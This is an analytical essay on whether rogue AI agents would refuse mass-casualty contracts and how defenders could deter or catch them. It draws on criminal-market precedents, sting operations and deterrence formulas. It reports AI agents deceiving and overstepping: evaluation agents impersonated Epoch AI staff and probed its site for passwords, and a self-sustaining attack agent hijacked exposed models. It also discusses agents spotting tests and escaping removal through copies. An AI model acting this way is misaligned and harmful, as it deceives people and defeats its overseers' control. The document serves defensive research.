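The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, often with little help from the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to follow. They offer a useful checklist, because a rogue population would meet some of them and clearly fail others:

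| Principle | What rogue agents might have | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A marketplace's list of members | A way to stop invented names and unlisted copies |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with fair costs | A shared interest in avoiding a crackdown | Equal costs, since refusing is hardest for poor agents |
| A say in the rules for those affected | Fast, cheap discussion and voting | One vote for each real member |
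| Monitors who answer to the members | The ability to read huge numbers of records | Records that agents could safely share |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Fines or bad ratings for minor offences | Time for a second warning after a terrible one |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Other agents to act as judges | Judges that both sides trust |
| Governments that tolerate self-organisation | Perhaps some tolerance for harmless agents | Any secure right to exist |
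| Small groups nested within larger ones | Lineages that manage their own copies | A body with authority over unrelated lineages |

Monitoring often took little effort in Ostrom's communities because people saw each other at work. In some Spanish irrigation systems, a farmer waiting for his turn at the water had reason to watch the farmer ahead of him and stood close enough to do so. A rogue agent cannot observe another agent's private contracts in this way.

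Ostrom's villages and groups of rogue agents differ most on the principle of small first penalties. Villagers could impose a modest fine for a first offence and keep the offender in the community, because the pasture or canal would survive one person taking too much. Rogue agents could do the same with a member that overcharged or missed a deadline. But if an agent took a mass-casualty contract, the others would have to stop it the first time.

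## How human criminal markets have restrained reckless sellers

People who run criminal markets have also faced sellers whose recklessness could draw the police to everyone. Some have banned certain kinds of business or expelled a partner, with no court to enforce the decision. The five cases here are the closest human precedents for what rogue agents would be attempting. Four took place mainly online, among people who used false names and often never met. The fifth, a network that sold nuclear technology, came closest to mass killing, but its clients were governments.

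Three of the cases involve ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Its developers usually rent it to other criminals, called affiliates, who break into victims' computers and split the ransom with the developers. The developers can set rules about targets, but each affiliate chooses whom to attack.

### Forums that banned ransomware advertising

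In May 2021, a ransomware group called DarkSide encrypted Colonial Pipeline's network. The attack shut down a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the US East Coast's fuel, according to The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* (2021). Ransomware became a daily topic in White House security briefings, and industry experts expected US authorities to go after the gangs and those who helped them.

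On 13 May, the administrators of XSS, a popular Russian-language crime forum, said they would ban ransomware sales, rentals and affiliate programmes. CyberScoop's *Russian cybercrime forum XSS claims to ban ransomware following Colonial Pipeline hack* reports their complaint that ransomware was attracting too much "hype" and outside attention, but warns that ransomware operators often make self-serving public statements. Another large forum, Exploit, introduced a similar ban. The administrators could enforce these bans by deleting posts, so they didn't have to find or punish anyone.

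If the stated reason was sincere, the bans support the first step of the argument, because self-interest was enough to make people restrict a profitable trade after one attack endangered them all.

DarkSide itself closed within days. Krebs on Security (2021) quotes a message in which the group claimed that somebody had seized its servers and moved its money to an unknown account. The United States denied any part in the closure, according to Flashpoint, which monitors criminal forums. A security firm cited in The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* thought DarkSide had tried harder than any other ransomware gang to avoid attention, but had picked the wrong target. A generally cautious seller can therefore endanger a whole market by misjudging one job.

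The other gangs kept working. Within minutes of the XSS announcement, a REvil representative replied that the gang would leave the forum and "go into private" in about a week, according to *Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads*. REvil and another gang, Avaddon, planned to rely on existing partners and recommendations. Some advertising also continued on the forums despite the ban. In the summer of 2021, Flashpoint described how a newer gang, AvosLocker, had got round it, and still ranked Exploit as the top source of ransomware advertising. Flashpoint sells this kind of monitoring, so it has some interest in showing that the threat persists, but REvil's own announcement also suggests that the bans moved business more than they ended it.

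The move to private dealing could matter more for a mass-casualty client than it did for ransomware. Affiliates who already knew REvil could carry on as before, but strangers now needed a recommendation, and a person planning a massacre would usually be a stranger. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent sellers, a ban that left the client only 100 to ask would cut the chance of an acceptance from 63 to 10 percent, but one that left 500 would cut it only to 39 percent.

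### LockBit and the children's hospital

LockBit, another ransomware group with affiliates, prohibited attacks on institutions where damage to files could lead to death. One of its affiliates attacked Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) on 18 December 2022. *Cybersecurity incident at SickKids hospital* (2023), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the attack encrypted only a few systems but delayed laboratory and imaging results and lengthened patients' waits.

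Nearly two weeks later, LockBit apologised, released a free program to unscramble the files, and said the partner responsible "is blocked and is no longer in our affiliate program". ITPro's *LockBit issues rare apology for Toronto SickKids ransomware attack* dates the apology to 30 December.

The group was unusually well placed to enforce its rule. The affiliate used LockBit's software, so its operators could identify him and cut off his access. They could also decrypt the files. They gave up one ransom and one partner, which was probably a small loss compared with the police attention that a child's death would have brought. Of the five cases, this one best supports the idea that a market can act against its own reckless members, because the operators publicly sided with the victim against someone who earned money for them.

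The episode is still weak evidence of effective enforcement. *LockBit 3.0 gives Sick Kids free decryptor* (2022) points out that LockBit never explained why it waited 13 days to release the decryptor. By 29 December, the hospital had restored half of its priority systems. ITBusiness.ca reported that the hospital's advisers were still assessing the decryptor on 1 January. Nobody outside the group could check whether the affiliate had gone or had come back under another name. The delay also suggests that bad publicity prompted the apology more than the rule did.

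The rule had not deterred the affiliate. Expulsion is a serious threat only to someone who expects to earn a lot from staying, and an affiliate who can move to a competing gang loses much less. LockBit could also reverse part of the damage, because scrambled files can be recovered, but expelling an agent two weeks after it helped with a massacre would not help the victims.

### ALPHV after the police action

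The ransomware group ALPHV, also called BlackCat, restricted targets too, but its own operators removed most of the restrictions. In December 2023, the US Department of Justice announced an operation in which police had seized the group's websites. Within hours, according to HIPAA Journal, a news site on medical privacy, an ALPHV spokesperson claimed to have taken the sites back, threatened to retaliate, and told affiliates that the restrictions were gone: "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere." The group encouraged attacks on hospitals and kept only its ban on attacks within the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet countries that includes Russia.

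The best evidence of what affiliates did next is *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued with the FBI and the health department. According to a February 2024 update, nearly 70 victims' data had appeared on ALPHV's leak site since mid-December, and affiliates had hit health care more often than any other sector. The agencies thought the attacks on health care were "likely" a response to the administrator's post.

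The advisory gives no percentage, and "most often" needn't mean most of the victims. If the 70 victims came from ten sectors, health care could lead with only 12 of them, or 17 percent. Gangs use leak sites mainly to expose victims who refuse to pay, so a hospital that paid quickly might never appear. The advisory supports the claim that affiliates turned towards hospitals, but without a comparable count from before the police operation, it doesn't show how large the shift was.

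One of the next victims was Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. The attack came in February 2024, about two months after ALPHV dropped its limits. It might have happened even without the police operation, because a payments company might not have counted as a hospital under the old restrictions, and the SickKids attack shows that an affiliate may ignore a rule that is still in force.

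Even so, ALPHV reacted as the acceptance condition would predict. By damaging the business, the police left its operators with less to lose from attacks on hospitals, just as a promise of total removal could leave a rogue agent with less to lose from a terrible contract. Restraint was also meant to avoid a police response, and it could no longer do so once the police had acted. Anger may have mattered too, since the operators presented the change as retaliation, and they may have hoped it would make the police back off.

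The one rule they kept fits this explanation. Most ransomware gangs operated out of Russia, according to The Record. If ALPHV's members lived there, they still had something to lose by attacking at home, because the Russian police could arrest them but had little reason to as long as the victims were abroad.

### Drug markets that ban fentanyl and weapons

Darknet markets are websites, hidden by anonymising software, where independent vendors sell illegal goods for cryptocurrency. Their operators take a share of the sales and can remove any vendor's listings. In late 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency said that major markets had begun to ban fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that easily causes fatal overdoses. The agency thought the operators had made a commercial decision, because deaths would bring unwanted police attention (Townsend, 2018, *Dark web dealers voluntarily ban deadly fentanyl*).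 The agency's lead investigator said the markets that refused fentanyl were the same ones that refused weapons and explosives (Becker's Hospital Review, *Some marketplaces on UK’s dark web refuse to sell fentanyl*).

The criminologist Roderic Broadhurst similarly explains in CityNews' *Darkweb police operations disrupt drug market* that operators who want to stay in business often ban the riskiest products, as they do with images of child abuse.

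Operators have also banned contract killing, but such a ban may reveal little about the person who wrote it. In the best-known example, Silk Road, the first large darknet drug market, prohibited listings for assassinations. Yet when a federal appeals court upheld the life sentence of the site's founder, Ross Ulbricht, in 2017, it described evidence that he had paid for five murders himself. There was no evidence that any of the murders took place.

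Hansa, a market with 3,600 dealers at its height, according to WIRED, adopted an early ban on fentanyl on 17 July 2017. The ban was less voluntary than it looked, because Dutch police had secretly controlled the site since 20 June and supported the change, which a moderator had proposed. According to Flashpoint, some members objected in the name of free markets and others approved on moral grounds. Some members had been petitioning for a ban for months before the police took over, so the demand for restraint was partly genuine.

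### Whether drug sellers obeyed

*Decoding hidden darknet networks* (Maras, Logie and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest study of compliance. It analysed the language of listings and the links between vendors on AlphaBay, a darknet market that banned fentanyl, and found that fentanyl was still on sale. Most of the trade was covert, though some vendors openly sold fentanyl patches. Others sold drugs that contained fentanyl without telling the buyer. The ban may therefore have made some sales more dangerous, because a person who takes fentanyl unknowingly is more likely to take too much.

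Rogue agents that banned one kind of contract might likewise push clients towards disguised ones.

Fentanyl has been a small part of the darknet drug trade. *Fentanyl availability on darknet markets* found 1,118 listings for fentanyl and its chemical relatives among 127,541 drug listings in early 2019, or just under 0.9 percent. The low share could reflect successful bans, weak demand or both. But 303 vendors posted those listings, so a buyer who needed only one still had plenty to choose from.

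Bans seem to have concentrated open sales on fewer markets. In 2019, one market, Wall Street, carried most of the fentanyl listings in a study of large darknet markets, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research reveals the impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*. When European police closed Archetyp and arrested its administrator in June 2025, Europol described it as one of the few markets that still allowed fentanyl, Reuters reported. This concentration gives police an obvious target, but it also helps buyers find sellers.

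### Where sellers went when markets closed

The Australian Institute of Criminology describes three darknet market closures in 2019 that had different effects. The operators of Dream closed it themselves, and its vendors spread to other markets, where total opioid listings rose. After the police took down Wall Street, vendors moved again. Only the takedown of Berlusconi, which had grown as other markets closed, was followed by a significant fall in total listings. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, the underlying study of 12 markets, found that closures, especially by the police, raised prices and reduced the availability of fentanyl in particular. Some vendors switched from fentanyl to other opioids or other drugs. Most of the effects were short-lived.

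An earlier operation, Onymous, targeted many markets in 2014 and had an even weaker effect on prices. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* that many dealers retired soon afterwards, but prices did not rise. This suggests that the remaining dealers could meet the demand.

Vendors were moving to new markets faster by 2025. Archetyp's vendors reappeared on forums within hours of its closure, according to *An archetypal drug market* by GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime. They used cryptographic signatures to prove their identities to old customers. In January 2026, researchers at UNSW, an Australian university, counted 12,818 drug listings on another market, Drughub, close to Archetyp's peak of 13,424.

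Sellers can also respond to a ban by changing the product. China restricted all fentanyl-type substances in May 2019. A year later, Lamy, Daniulaityte and colleagues collected nearly twelve weeks of opioid listings from Empire Market, then the largest darknet market, for *Etazene, safer than heroin and fentanyl* (2021). They found 17 synthetic opioids from outside the fentanyl family, 14 of which had not been on sale on the largest market of 2018 and early 2019. Vendors advertised nearly half of these listings as shipping from China, and the researchers suggest that several Chinese vendors had got round the ban by introducing new drugs. Illicitly made fentanyl still accounted for 4.4 percent of all the opioid listings.

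The same study illustrates the third step of the argument. All 195 listings for etazene, the most widely advertised of the 17 drugs, came from a single vendor name. That vendor made 163 sales during the study. Even if every other vendor on the world's largest darknet market had refused to stock the drug, buyers in Europe and beyond could still have ordered it.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of engineers and businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also supplied Libya with drawings of a nuclear weapon.

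The ban combined a treaty with national laws. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries also agreed on common limits on exports of sensitive equipment. They wanted to prevent nuclear war and protect their own advantage, and they enforced the limits through export licences, customs checks and intelligence work. Governments had sometimes helped allies, as France helped Israel in the 1950s, but very few suppliers would have sold an enrichment plant to Libya.

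Khan's network got around many of those refusals. Its clients needed only one willing supplier, and the network had most of what they wanted. The other suppliers' restraint still helped, because it forced the network to make or buy parts through companies in several countries. This took years and gave intelligence services many chances to watch. In October 2003, American and European authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December without having built a bomb.

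Khan was also reckless for a different reason than the nearly bankrupt agent. His wealth and fame gave him a great deal to lose, but he was a national hero in a country with nuclear weapons and could expect a mild punishment. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, the president pardoned him, and he spent about five years under house arrest. How much senior officials had known about his sales remains disputed. In the acceptance condition, his *V* was high but his *q* was low. Rogue agents with a powerful protector might be willing to sell for the same reason.

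### When restraint held and when it broke down

The limits differed in who could enforce them and in how sellers escaped them:

| Case | What the enforcers controlled | How the limit failed | Effect of state pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime forums | Advertising space | Gangs dealt privately or kept advertising | Fear of a crackdown prompted the ban |
| LockBit | Its software and decryption keys | An affiliate ignored the rule | Unclear |
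| ALPHV | Its software and decryption keys | The operators dropped the limits | A police operation came just before the reversal |
| Drug markets | Listings and vendor accounts | Vendors hid sales, moved or changed drugs | Fear encouraged bans, but closures scattered vendors |
| Khan network | Exports from their own countries | Clients found a supplier outside the agreement | It slowed the network and eventually ended it |

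None of the limits worked completely. They worked best when the enforcer provided something the seller needed and could withdraw it with little loss to itself, as LockBit could with its software. Sellers who could get the same thing elsewhere were the hardest to restrain. A vendor who lost one drug market could move to a dozen others, and REvil had enough partners to operate without a forum.

State pressure seems to have strengthened restraint while people still hoped to avoid the worst of it. The forum administrators and drug-market operators acted because they expected trouble and believed that giving up one kind of business might let them keep the rest. ALPHV's operators dropped their limits after the state had already acted against them. This suggests that a threat restrains sellers more when it depends on their behaviour than when it has already been carried out.

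The evidence for that conclusion is thin because it depends heavily on ALPHV. DarkSide also claimed to have lost its servers and money, but its operators closed down instead of inviting attacks on hospitals. Many dealers retired after Operation Onymous. A police operation can therefore drive some sellers out and make others more reckless, and its average effect may be good even if its worst effect is terrible. The average may be the right measure for ransomware, but with mass-casualty contracts, one seller that reacts like ALPHV could outweigh many that quit.

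The state can also do more than frighten people. Intercepting Libya's centrifuge parts stopped a delivery whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

### Restraint that nobody sees

Successful restraint leaves hardly any trace, so these cases may make bans look weaker than they are. Suppose 200 affiliates each find a poorly defended hospital in a year, and a rule leads 190 of them to leave it alone. The public hears about ten attacks and may conclude that the rule is worthless, although it prevented 95 percent of the potential attacks. LockBit's rule became famous because somebody broke it. Khan's customers are known because they found a seller, while a supplier that turned them down may have left no record.

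Other gaps in the record make bans look stronger. A simple count of listings misses covert fentanyl sales, which Maras and colleagues found only by learning to read vendors' coded language. If the police concentrate on markets that allow fentanyl, most of the surviving markets will be ones that ban it, even if no operator ever changed a rule. And LockBit made its apology to SickKids public because it wanted people to see it.

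A better test would count the jobs that sellers refused as well as the attacks that happened. Researchers might find some refusals by reading criminal groups' private messages, or by comparing the victims of gangs that had the same skills but different rules. Without such a count, the five cases aren't enough to estimate a human value for *p*, the chance that a given seller accepts.

This matters less for the third step of the argument, because affiliates in the example still attacked ten hospitals, however many refusals went unseen.

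### What does not carry over to AI agents

Unlike a human criminal, a rogue agent has no body to arrest. Police could arrest Archetyp's administrator, and even ALPHV's members seemed to fear the police near home. The nearest equivalents for an agent are losing its machines and its money. DarkSide's account of its closure is therefore a better guide than any arrest, because the group claimed to have lost both. But a gang that loses its servers still has members who know how to build new ones, while an agent no longer exists if none of its copies survive.

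The human cases are too optimistic a guide to how well markets could restrain AI agents, because agents can be copied. When LockBit expelled an affiliate, it knew it had expelled one person. If an agent has 50 copies, each can apply to a different marketplace on the same day. Copying also weakens the signatures that Archetyp's vendors used to carry their reputations with them. A vendor has reason to guard the secret key behind his signature, because anyone who holds it can use his reputation. Fifty copies of an agent could all hold the same key, so one copy could earn trust through honest work while another used that trust to get a terrible contract.

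Human markets also move slowly enough for people to intervene. REvil expected to need a week to withdraw from the forums, LockBit took nearly two weeks to disown an attack, and Khan's network delivered equipment over years. The Khan case is reassuring mainly because the goods had to travel by ship. Agents could agree on a contract and, if the work involved only information, finish it before anyone noticed. But agents might also be faster enforcers, and a client who had to buy materials or recruit people would still face human delays.

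Criminals usually have families and a country to live in, which gives governments leverage that doesn't depend on the criminals' business. This probably explains why ALPHV kept its ban on attacks in former Soviet countries. A rogue agent may have no home country whose police it must avoid provoking. It may also have no government to protect it the way Pakistan protected Khan, which would make it easier to eliminate once found.

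People can leave crime and live on other income, as many dealers did after Operation Onymous. Retirement protects the public because a dealer with savings or an ordinary job no longer needs the next customer. A rogue agent that loses its usual income still has to pay for its computing. Unless it can shut down and wait, pressure that would lead a dealer to quit could make the agent more willing to take a contract it had always refused.

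## Defenders who pose as clients

A client planning a massacre has to approach agents that know nothing about him, so a police officer can send the same message and see which agents answer. This is a sting, an operation in which a defender poses as a client to find, deter or remove willing sellers.

### From a fake offer to a removal

The defender makes an offer that looks like one from a mass-casualty client. Most agents ignore or refuse it, but perhaps one agrees. The defender then has to identify that agent by finding the machines it runs on and the accounts that pay for them. The defender can then remove the agent by having the machines shut down and the money frozen, or leave it running for a while to study it.

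Let *s* be the probability that a seller is eliminated after accepting a fake offer. If defenders identify 70 percent of the sellers that accept and remove 70 percent of those, *s* is about 0.5. It could be much higher than *q*, the risk from a real contract, because in a sting the defenders choose when the deal happens, keep every message and control the account the payment comes from.

Studying a seller before removing it may lead investigators to its other copies, but a real client might reach it in the meantime. If the chance of this is one in a thousand each day, the risk over a month is about 3 percent. That risk may be worth taking to find 49 other copies.

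Stings can reduce the danger in three ways. Agents that fear a trap may refuse real offers too. Defenders can remove the agents that accept. And if agents can't tell defenders from clients, a real client may fail to make a deal even after finding a willing agent.

### How many offers have to be fake

Suppose a share *f* of the offers an agent receives is fake, and the agent can't tell which ones. Accepting a real offer is worth *B* − *qV*, the payment minus the expected loss from the acceptance condition. A fake offer pays nothing and costs the agent *sV* on average. Accepting is therefore worth

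(1 − *f*)(*B* − *qV*) − *fsV*.

The agent refuses when this is negative, which happens once

*f* > (*B* − *qV*)/(*B* − *qV* + *sV*).

Take the agent with a *V* of 100, and suppose the payment is 10, *q* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.5. A real offer is worth 8 to it and a fake one costs it 50, so the threshold is 8/58, or about 14 percent. This agent would accept if it were sure of the client, but it refuses if one offer in seven comes from the police. For the nearly bankrupt agent with a *V* of 10, a real offer is worth 9.8 and a fake one costs only 5, so the threshold is about 66 percent. Here is how the threshold changes with *s*:

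| Survival value (*V*) | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 66% | 52% |
| 30 | 76% | 39% | 26% |
| 100 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| 200 | 23% | 6% | 3% |

Even if defenders removed nine in ten of the sellers that accepted a fake offer, the nearly bankrupt agent would keep accepting until more than half of the offers it received were fake. A higher payment also raises the threshold. At a payment of 40, the agent with a *V* of 100 refuses only when *f* is above 43 percent.

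The formula applies only if a fake client never pays. If agents insist on payment in advance and can pass the money to other copies before defenders act, the threshold for the agent with a *V* of 100 rises from 14 to 17 percent. The nearly bankrupt agent would then accept even if it knew that every offer was fake, because a payment of 10 exceeds its expected loss of 5.

The relevant figure is the share of offers that are fake, and a real client may make many offers. Ten clients who each ask 1,000 agents would make 10,000 offers. Defenders would need about 1,600 fake offers to make up 14 percent of the total and about 19,600 to make up 66 percent. Software could send that many, though making each one convincing would be harder. But mass-casualty clients are so rare that there may be no real offers for months, and during that time even a small programme of stings would account for all the offers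 agents see.

An agent acts on what it believes *f* to be, so a sting deters only the agents that hear about it. Because a government can easily claim that many offers are fake, agents may doubt the claim. News that a particular seller has disappeared after a sting would be more convincing. Stings can therefore deter agents with much to lose, but defenders have to catch those with little to lose.

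### Catching the sellers that fear does not stop

Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents would accept a contract whatever the risk. In each round, defenders make every remaining agent a fake offer and remove half of those that accept. On average, ten of the willing agents remain after one round and fewer than one after five. But there is still a 47 percent chance that at least one remains after five rounds, and bringing this down to 2 percent takes ten rounds, or about 10,000 fake offers.

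This calculation is optimistic. It assumes that defenders can reach every agent a client can, and that a seller that escaped one round is no better than the others at escaping the next. It also leaves out new reckless agents, which careless retraining could keep producing, so the rounds might never end.

The same offers would also help to measure *p*, the chance that an agent accepts. If two of 1,000 independent agents accepted, *p* at that price would probably be between 0.02 and 0.7 percent. Repeating the offers at other prices would show how much more danger a rich client poses than a poor one. Some agents would refuse only because they suspected a trap, though, so the estimates would be too low.

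### What distrust does to a criminal market

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio examined how dishonesty affects underground trade. They looked at open chat channels where thieves advertised stolen card numbers and bank logins for a tiny fraction of what the accounts held. They thought it made little sense to take the mass of advertising as a sign of a huge and efficient trade, as other researchers had, because a thief who could easily empty an account wouldn't sell the login for a few dollars.

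Herley and Florêncio argued that the channels were full of "rippers", who took buyers' money and delivered nothing. Buyers couldn't tell rippers from sellers who would deliver, so they wouldn't pay much to anyone, and thieves with valuable goods had little reason to sell there. Herley and Florêncio compared the effect to a tax on every transaction. Members of established gangs avoided it by dealing with people they already knew, while newcomers stayed in the open channels and cheated one another.

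Stings would add to this tax, especially if police also posed as sellers. Suppose a completed job is worth 40 to a client, and half the agents that agree to do it are cheats or police. A client who has to pay in advance will then offer no more than 20. An agent with a *V* of 100 and a *q* of 0.3 would accept 40 but needs at least 30, so it refuses, and the police have prevented the deal without identifying anyone.

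Such distrust would probably hinder a mass-casualty client more than a dealer in stolen cards. The client is usually a first-time buyer with no contacts in the trade, and can't place a small trial order to see whether the seller is honest.

Jason Franklin, Vern Paxson and colleagues suggested in 2007 that defenders could sabotage these chat markets by building up good reputations under false names and then cheating their customers, or by making false complaints about reliable sellers. Herley and Florêncio's argument gives some reason to think this would work, but they applied economic reasoning to other people's observations and didn't count how many deals failed because of distrust.

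Criminals have also since found ways to limit the damage. Darknet drug markets publish customers' ratings, and many use escrow, in which the market's operator holds the payment until the goods arrive. These arrangements suit drugs, which the same vendor sells hundreds of times. An agent selling help with a massacre is unlikely to have reviews from previous clients, and few operators would want to hold the money. Still, the agent could build a reputation by doing ordinary work under the same name. Distrust also does little to stop a client who knows a seller personally, so it mostly protects the public from clients without such contacts.

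### Uranium buyers who were police officers

Police and intelligence services have long posed as buyers of nuclear material. In February 2006, officers in Georgia arrested Oleg Khintsagov, a small-time Russian trader who had brought about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium to Tbilisi. He hoped to sell it for around $1 million to a man he believed was a foreign buyer. He claimed to have access to several kilograms more, but investigators never found it.

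In March 2010, two Armenians, a retired physicist and a businessman who had reportedly lost his money, took 18 grams of uranium to Tbilisi by train to sell. They believed the buyer represented an Islamist group, but he was another undercover officer. According to the investigation, their supplier was a man whom border guards had caught with similar uranium in 2003.

Moldovan police ran several operations of the same kind with help from the FBI. Desmond Butler and Vadim Ghirda reported for the Associated Press in 2015 that gangs had tried four times in five years to sell radioactive material through Moldova to extremists. In the 2011 case, the police arrested the middleman after a sample changed hands, but the suspected ringleader got away, possibly with more uranium. Some of those convicted served short sentences, and a few went back to smuggling.

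The stings caught these sellers, who all accepted fake offers. The evidence that stings deter others is weaker, because people kept bringing uranium to strangers after newspapers had reported the earlier arrests. However, nobody can count the people who had access to uranium and didn't try to sell it because they feared the police. The bankrupt businessman fits the calculation for an agent with little to lose, though other sellers may have misjudged the risk.

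Researchers who collect smuggling cases, such as Lyudmila Zaitseva, have long noted that the known buyers were often undercover officers, informants or journalists. Such cases make *f* look too high, because police know about all their own stings but not about all real sales. Suppose 18 of 20 known buyers were officers, an apparent *f* of 90 percent. If investigators hear of only one real purchase in ten, the two real buyers they know about imply 20 in total, and the true share is 18 in 38, or 47 percent. That would deter the agent with a *V* of 100 but not the one with a *V* of 10.

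Uranium, like Khan's centrifuge parts, is also easier to police than software, because officers can seize it. An AI agent that delivered its work to defenders could still keep a copy.

### Decoys that have attracted AI agents

Nobody appears to have published the results of a sting in which police offered an AI agent money to help kill people. The nearest evidence comes from honeypots, decoy computer systems that defenders watch to see who attacks them. These offer an agent something to steal rather than paid work.

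In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service, and it reported the results that October. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), criminals had built an attack agent that ran on other people's AI models. They sent the agent's entire instructions to the decoy, expecting a real model to carry them out. The instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval to find new targets, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The decoy recorded the instructions but didn't act on them.

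People operated this agent, so it isn't rogue by the definition used here. But a rogue agent might copy the way it solved the problem of paying for computing, which was to use stolen models to look for more models to steal. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's researchers, who saw "a design meant to sustain itself". An agent like this would have a reason to visit a decoy even if it never looked for clients.

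Learning what the agent was for was much easier than finding the people behind it. Symantec logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. TechRadar points out that the company didn't say how many attackers sent them or how many victims the agent had compromised. In terms of the threshold, the decoy got a very good response, but there is no evidence that *s* was above zero.

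Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes catches similar to Symantec's. Three separate operators connected their attack tools to Zenity's decoys between March and May 2026. Two of the tools were frameworks for breaking into systems autonomously.

Fully autonomous attackers have been much rarer. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe a honeypot that Palisade Research built to recognise AI agents. By early 2026 it had recorded over 21 million connection attempts. Of these, 14 seemed to come from AI agents, and only three of those passed both of Palisade's checks. The honeypot received a small part of the world's attacks, and mostly the kind that go after any easy target. Even so, one possible agent in 1.5 million attempts suggests that defenders may wait a long time for willing sellers to turn up,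 and that a sting would have to approach agents directly.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose decoys for rogue agents in particular. Defenders could place fake servers, login details and cryptocurrency wallets where only an intruder would look. They call the idea speculative and add that nobody yet knows how to tell whether people control an autonomous agent.

### Epoch AI's hotline for intruders

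In October 2026, AI agents attacked Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, and Epoch decided to talk to them. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed the organisation's site and impersonated its staff. They accessed no private data. The agents came from Trajectory Labs, a research company that was testing how they behaved when given an impossible task.

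TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news article, reports that Trajectory Labs had told the agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began searching Epoch's site for administrators' passwords and private records. Epoch noticed and opened a hotline for them to write to its employees. Within three hours, Epoch received 487 messages from the agents and 36,411 requests to an access point it had planted for them. Some of the messages used the names of real Epoch employees, and others claimed to come from engineers or reviewers who needed the data.

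The agents willingly used a channel that their target had set up, which is encouraging for anyone planning a sting. But they lied about who they were, which is a warning that agents caught this way may be hard to identify. Epoch learned where these agents came from because Trajectory Labs read its own agents' transcripts and got in touch the next morning, and a rogue agent has no evaluator to do that. Even then, Epoch hadn't independently confirmed Trajectory Labs' claim that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

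Both this case and Symantec's show that decoys can attract agents and collect useful evidence about them. Neither is much evidence of how agents would respond to an offer to pay for killing, which they might refuse at once because of their training. The agents in Epoch's case had also been told to keep trying at an impossible task, so they may have tried any option they found.

### Whether fake demand creates sellers

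A defender who poses as a client may tempt someone into offering help they would otherwise never have offered. German intelligence faced this accusation after its best-known nuclear sting. In August 1994, smugglers brought about 363 grams of plutonium from Moscow to Munich on a passenger flight, for buyers working with the German authorities. Critics said the authorities had created the demand and put the passengers at risk, and the German parliament held an inquiry.

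Rogue agents could respond to false demand in the same way. Suppose an agent had to spend 20 to learn the work and would gain 8 from each real contract. If it saw ten offers and believed them all, it would expect to earn 80 and would invest. If it knew that half were fake, it would expect to lose 21 each time it accepted, so it wouldn't invest. Fake offers therefore attract agents that underestimate how many are fake. Herley and Florêncio similarly complained that the security industry was recruiting its own opponents by exaggerating the profits of cybercrime.

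Defenders can limit this effect. They could publicise the number of stings rather than the size of the demand, and make private offers to agents already known to sell criminal services instead of advertising to everyone. They should also avoid offering more than a real client could pay. If real clients have 10 to spend, a fake offer of 40 will mostly catch agents that no real client could have hired.

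The defenders should also end the operation before the seller does any dangerous work. Otherwise, an agent that escapes can sell that work to the next client.

### Wary sellers and surviving copies

A sting removes the agents that are easiest to fool. Suppose 15 of 20 willing sellers accept any offer, while the other five accept a stranger's offer only one time in twenty. If defenders remove the first 15, a real client's chance of finding a seller falls from near certainty to about 23 percent. This is a large improvement, because sellers that suspect everyone turn away real clients too. But a client who earned enough trust that each of the five would accept half the time would still have a 97 percent chance. Repeated stings would also favour wary lineages, as any form of removal favours the agents that avoid it.

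AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use and may behave differently when they do. For example, Google's agents stopped after finding that the companies they had broken into were real, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study by Ferguson-Walter and others in which all 120 professional testers exploring a network interacted with its decoys, even when the researchers had warned them about the decoys. This suggests that a good decoy can still work after a warning. The study is poor evidence about deterrence, though, because the testers had nothing to lose if they were caught.

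Copies are a more serious problem. The lineage in the earlier example is worth 100 and has 50 equal copies. If a sting can catch only the copy that accepts, a copy that cares about the whole lineage risks losing 2 rather than 100, and the threshold rises from 14 to 91 percent. If defenders who catch one copy have an even chance of then eliminating all the others, the threshold falls to 26 percent. Tracing relatives therefore deters such a lineage far more than sending more offers does.

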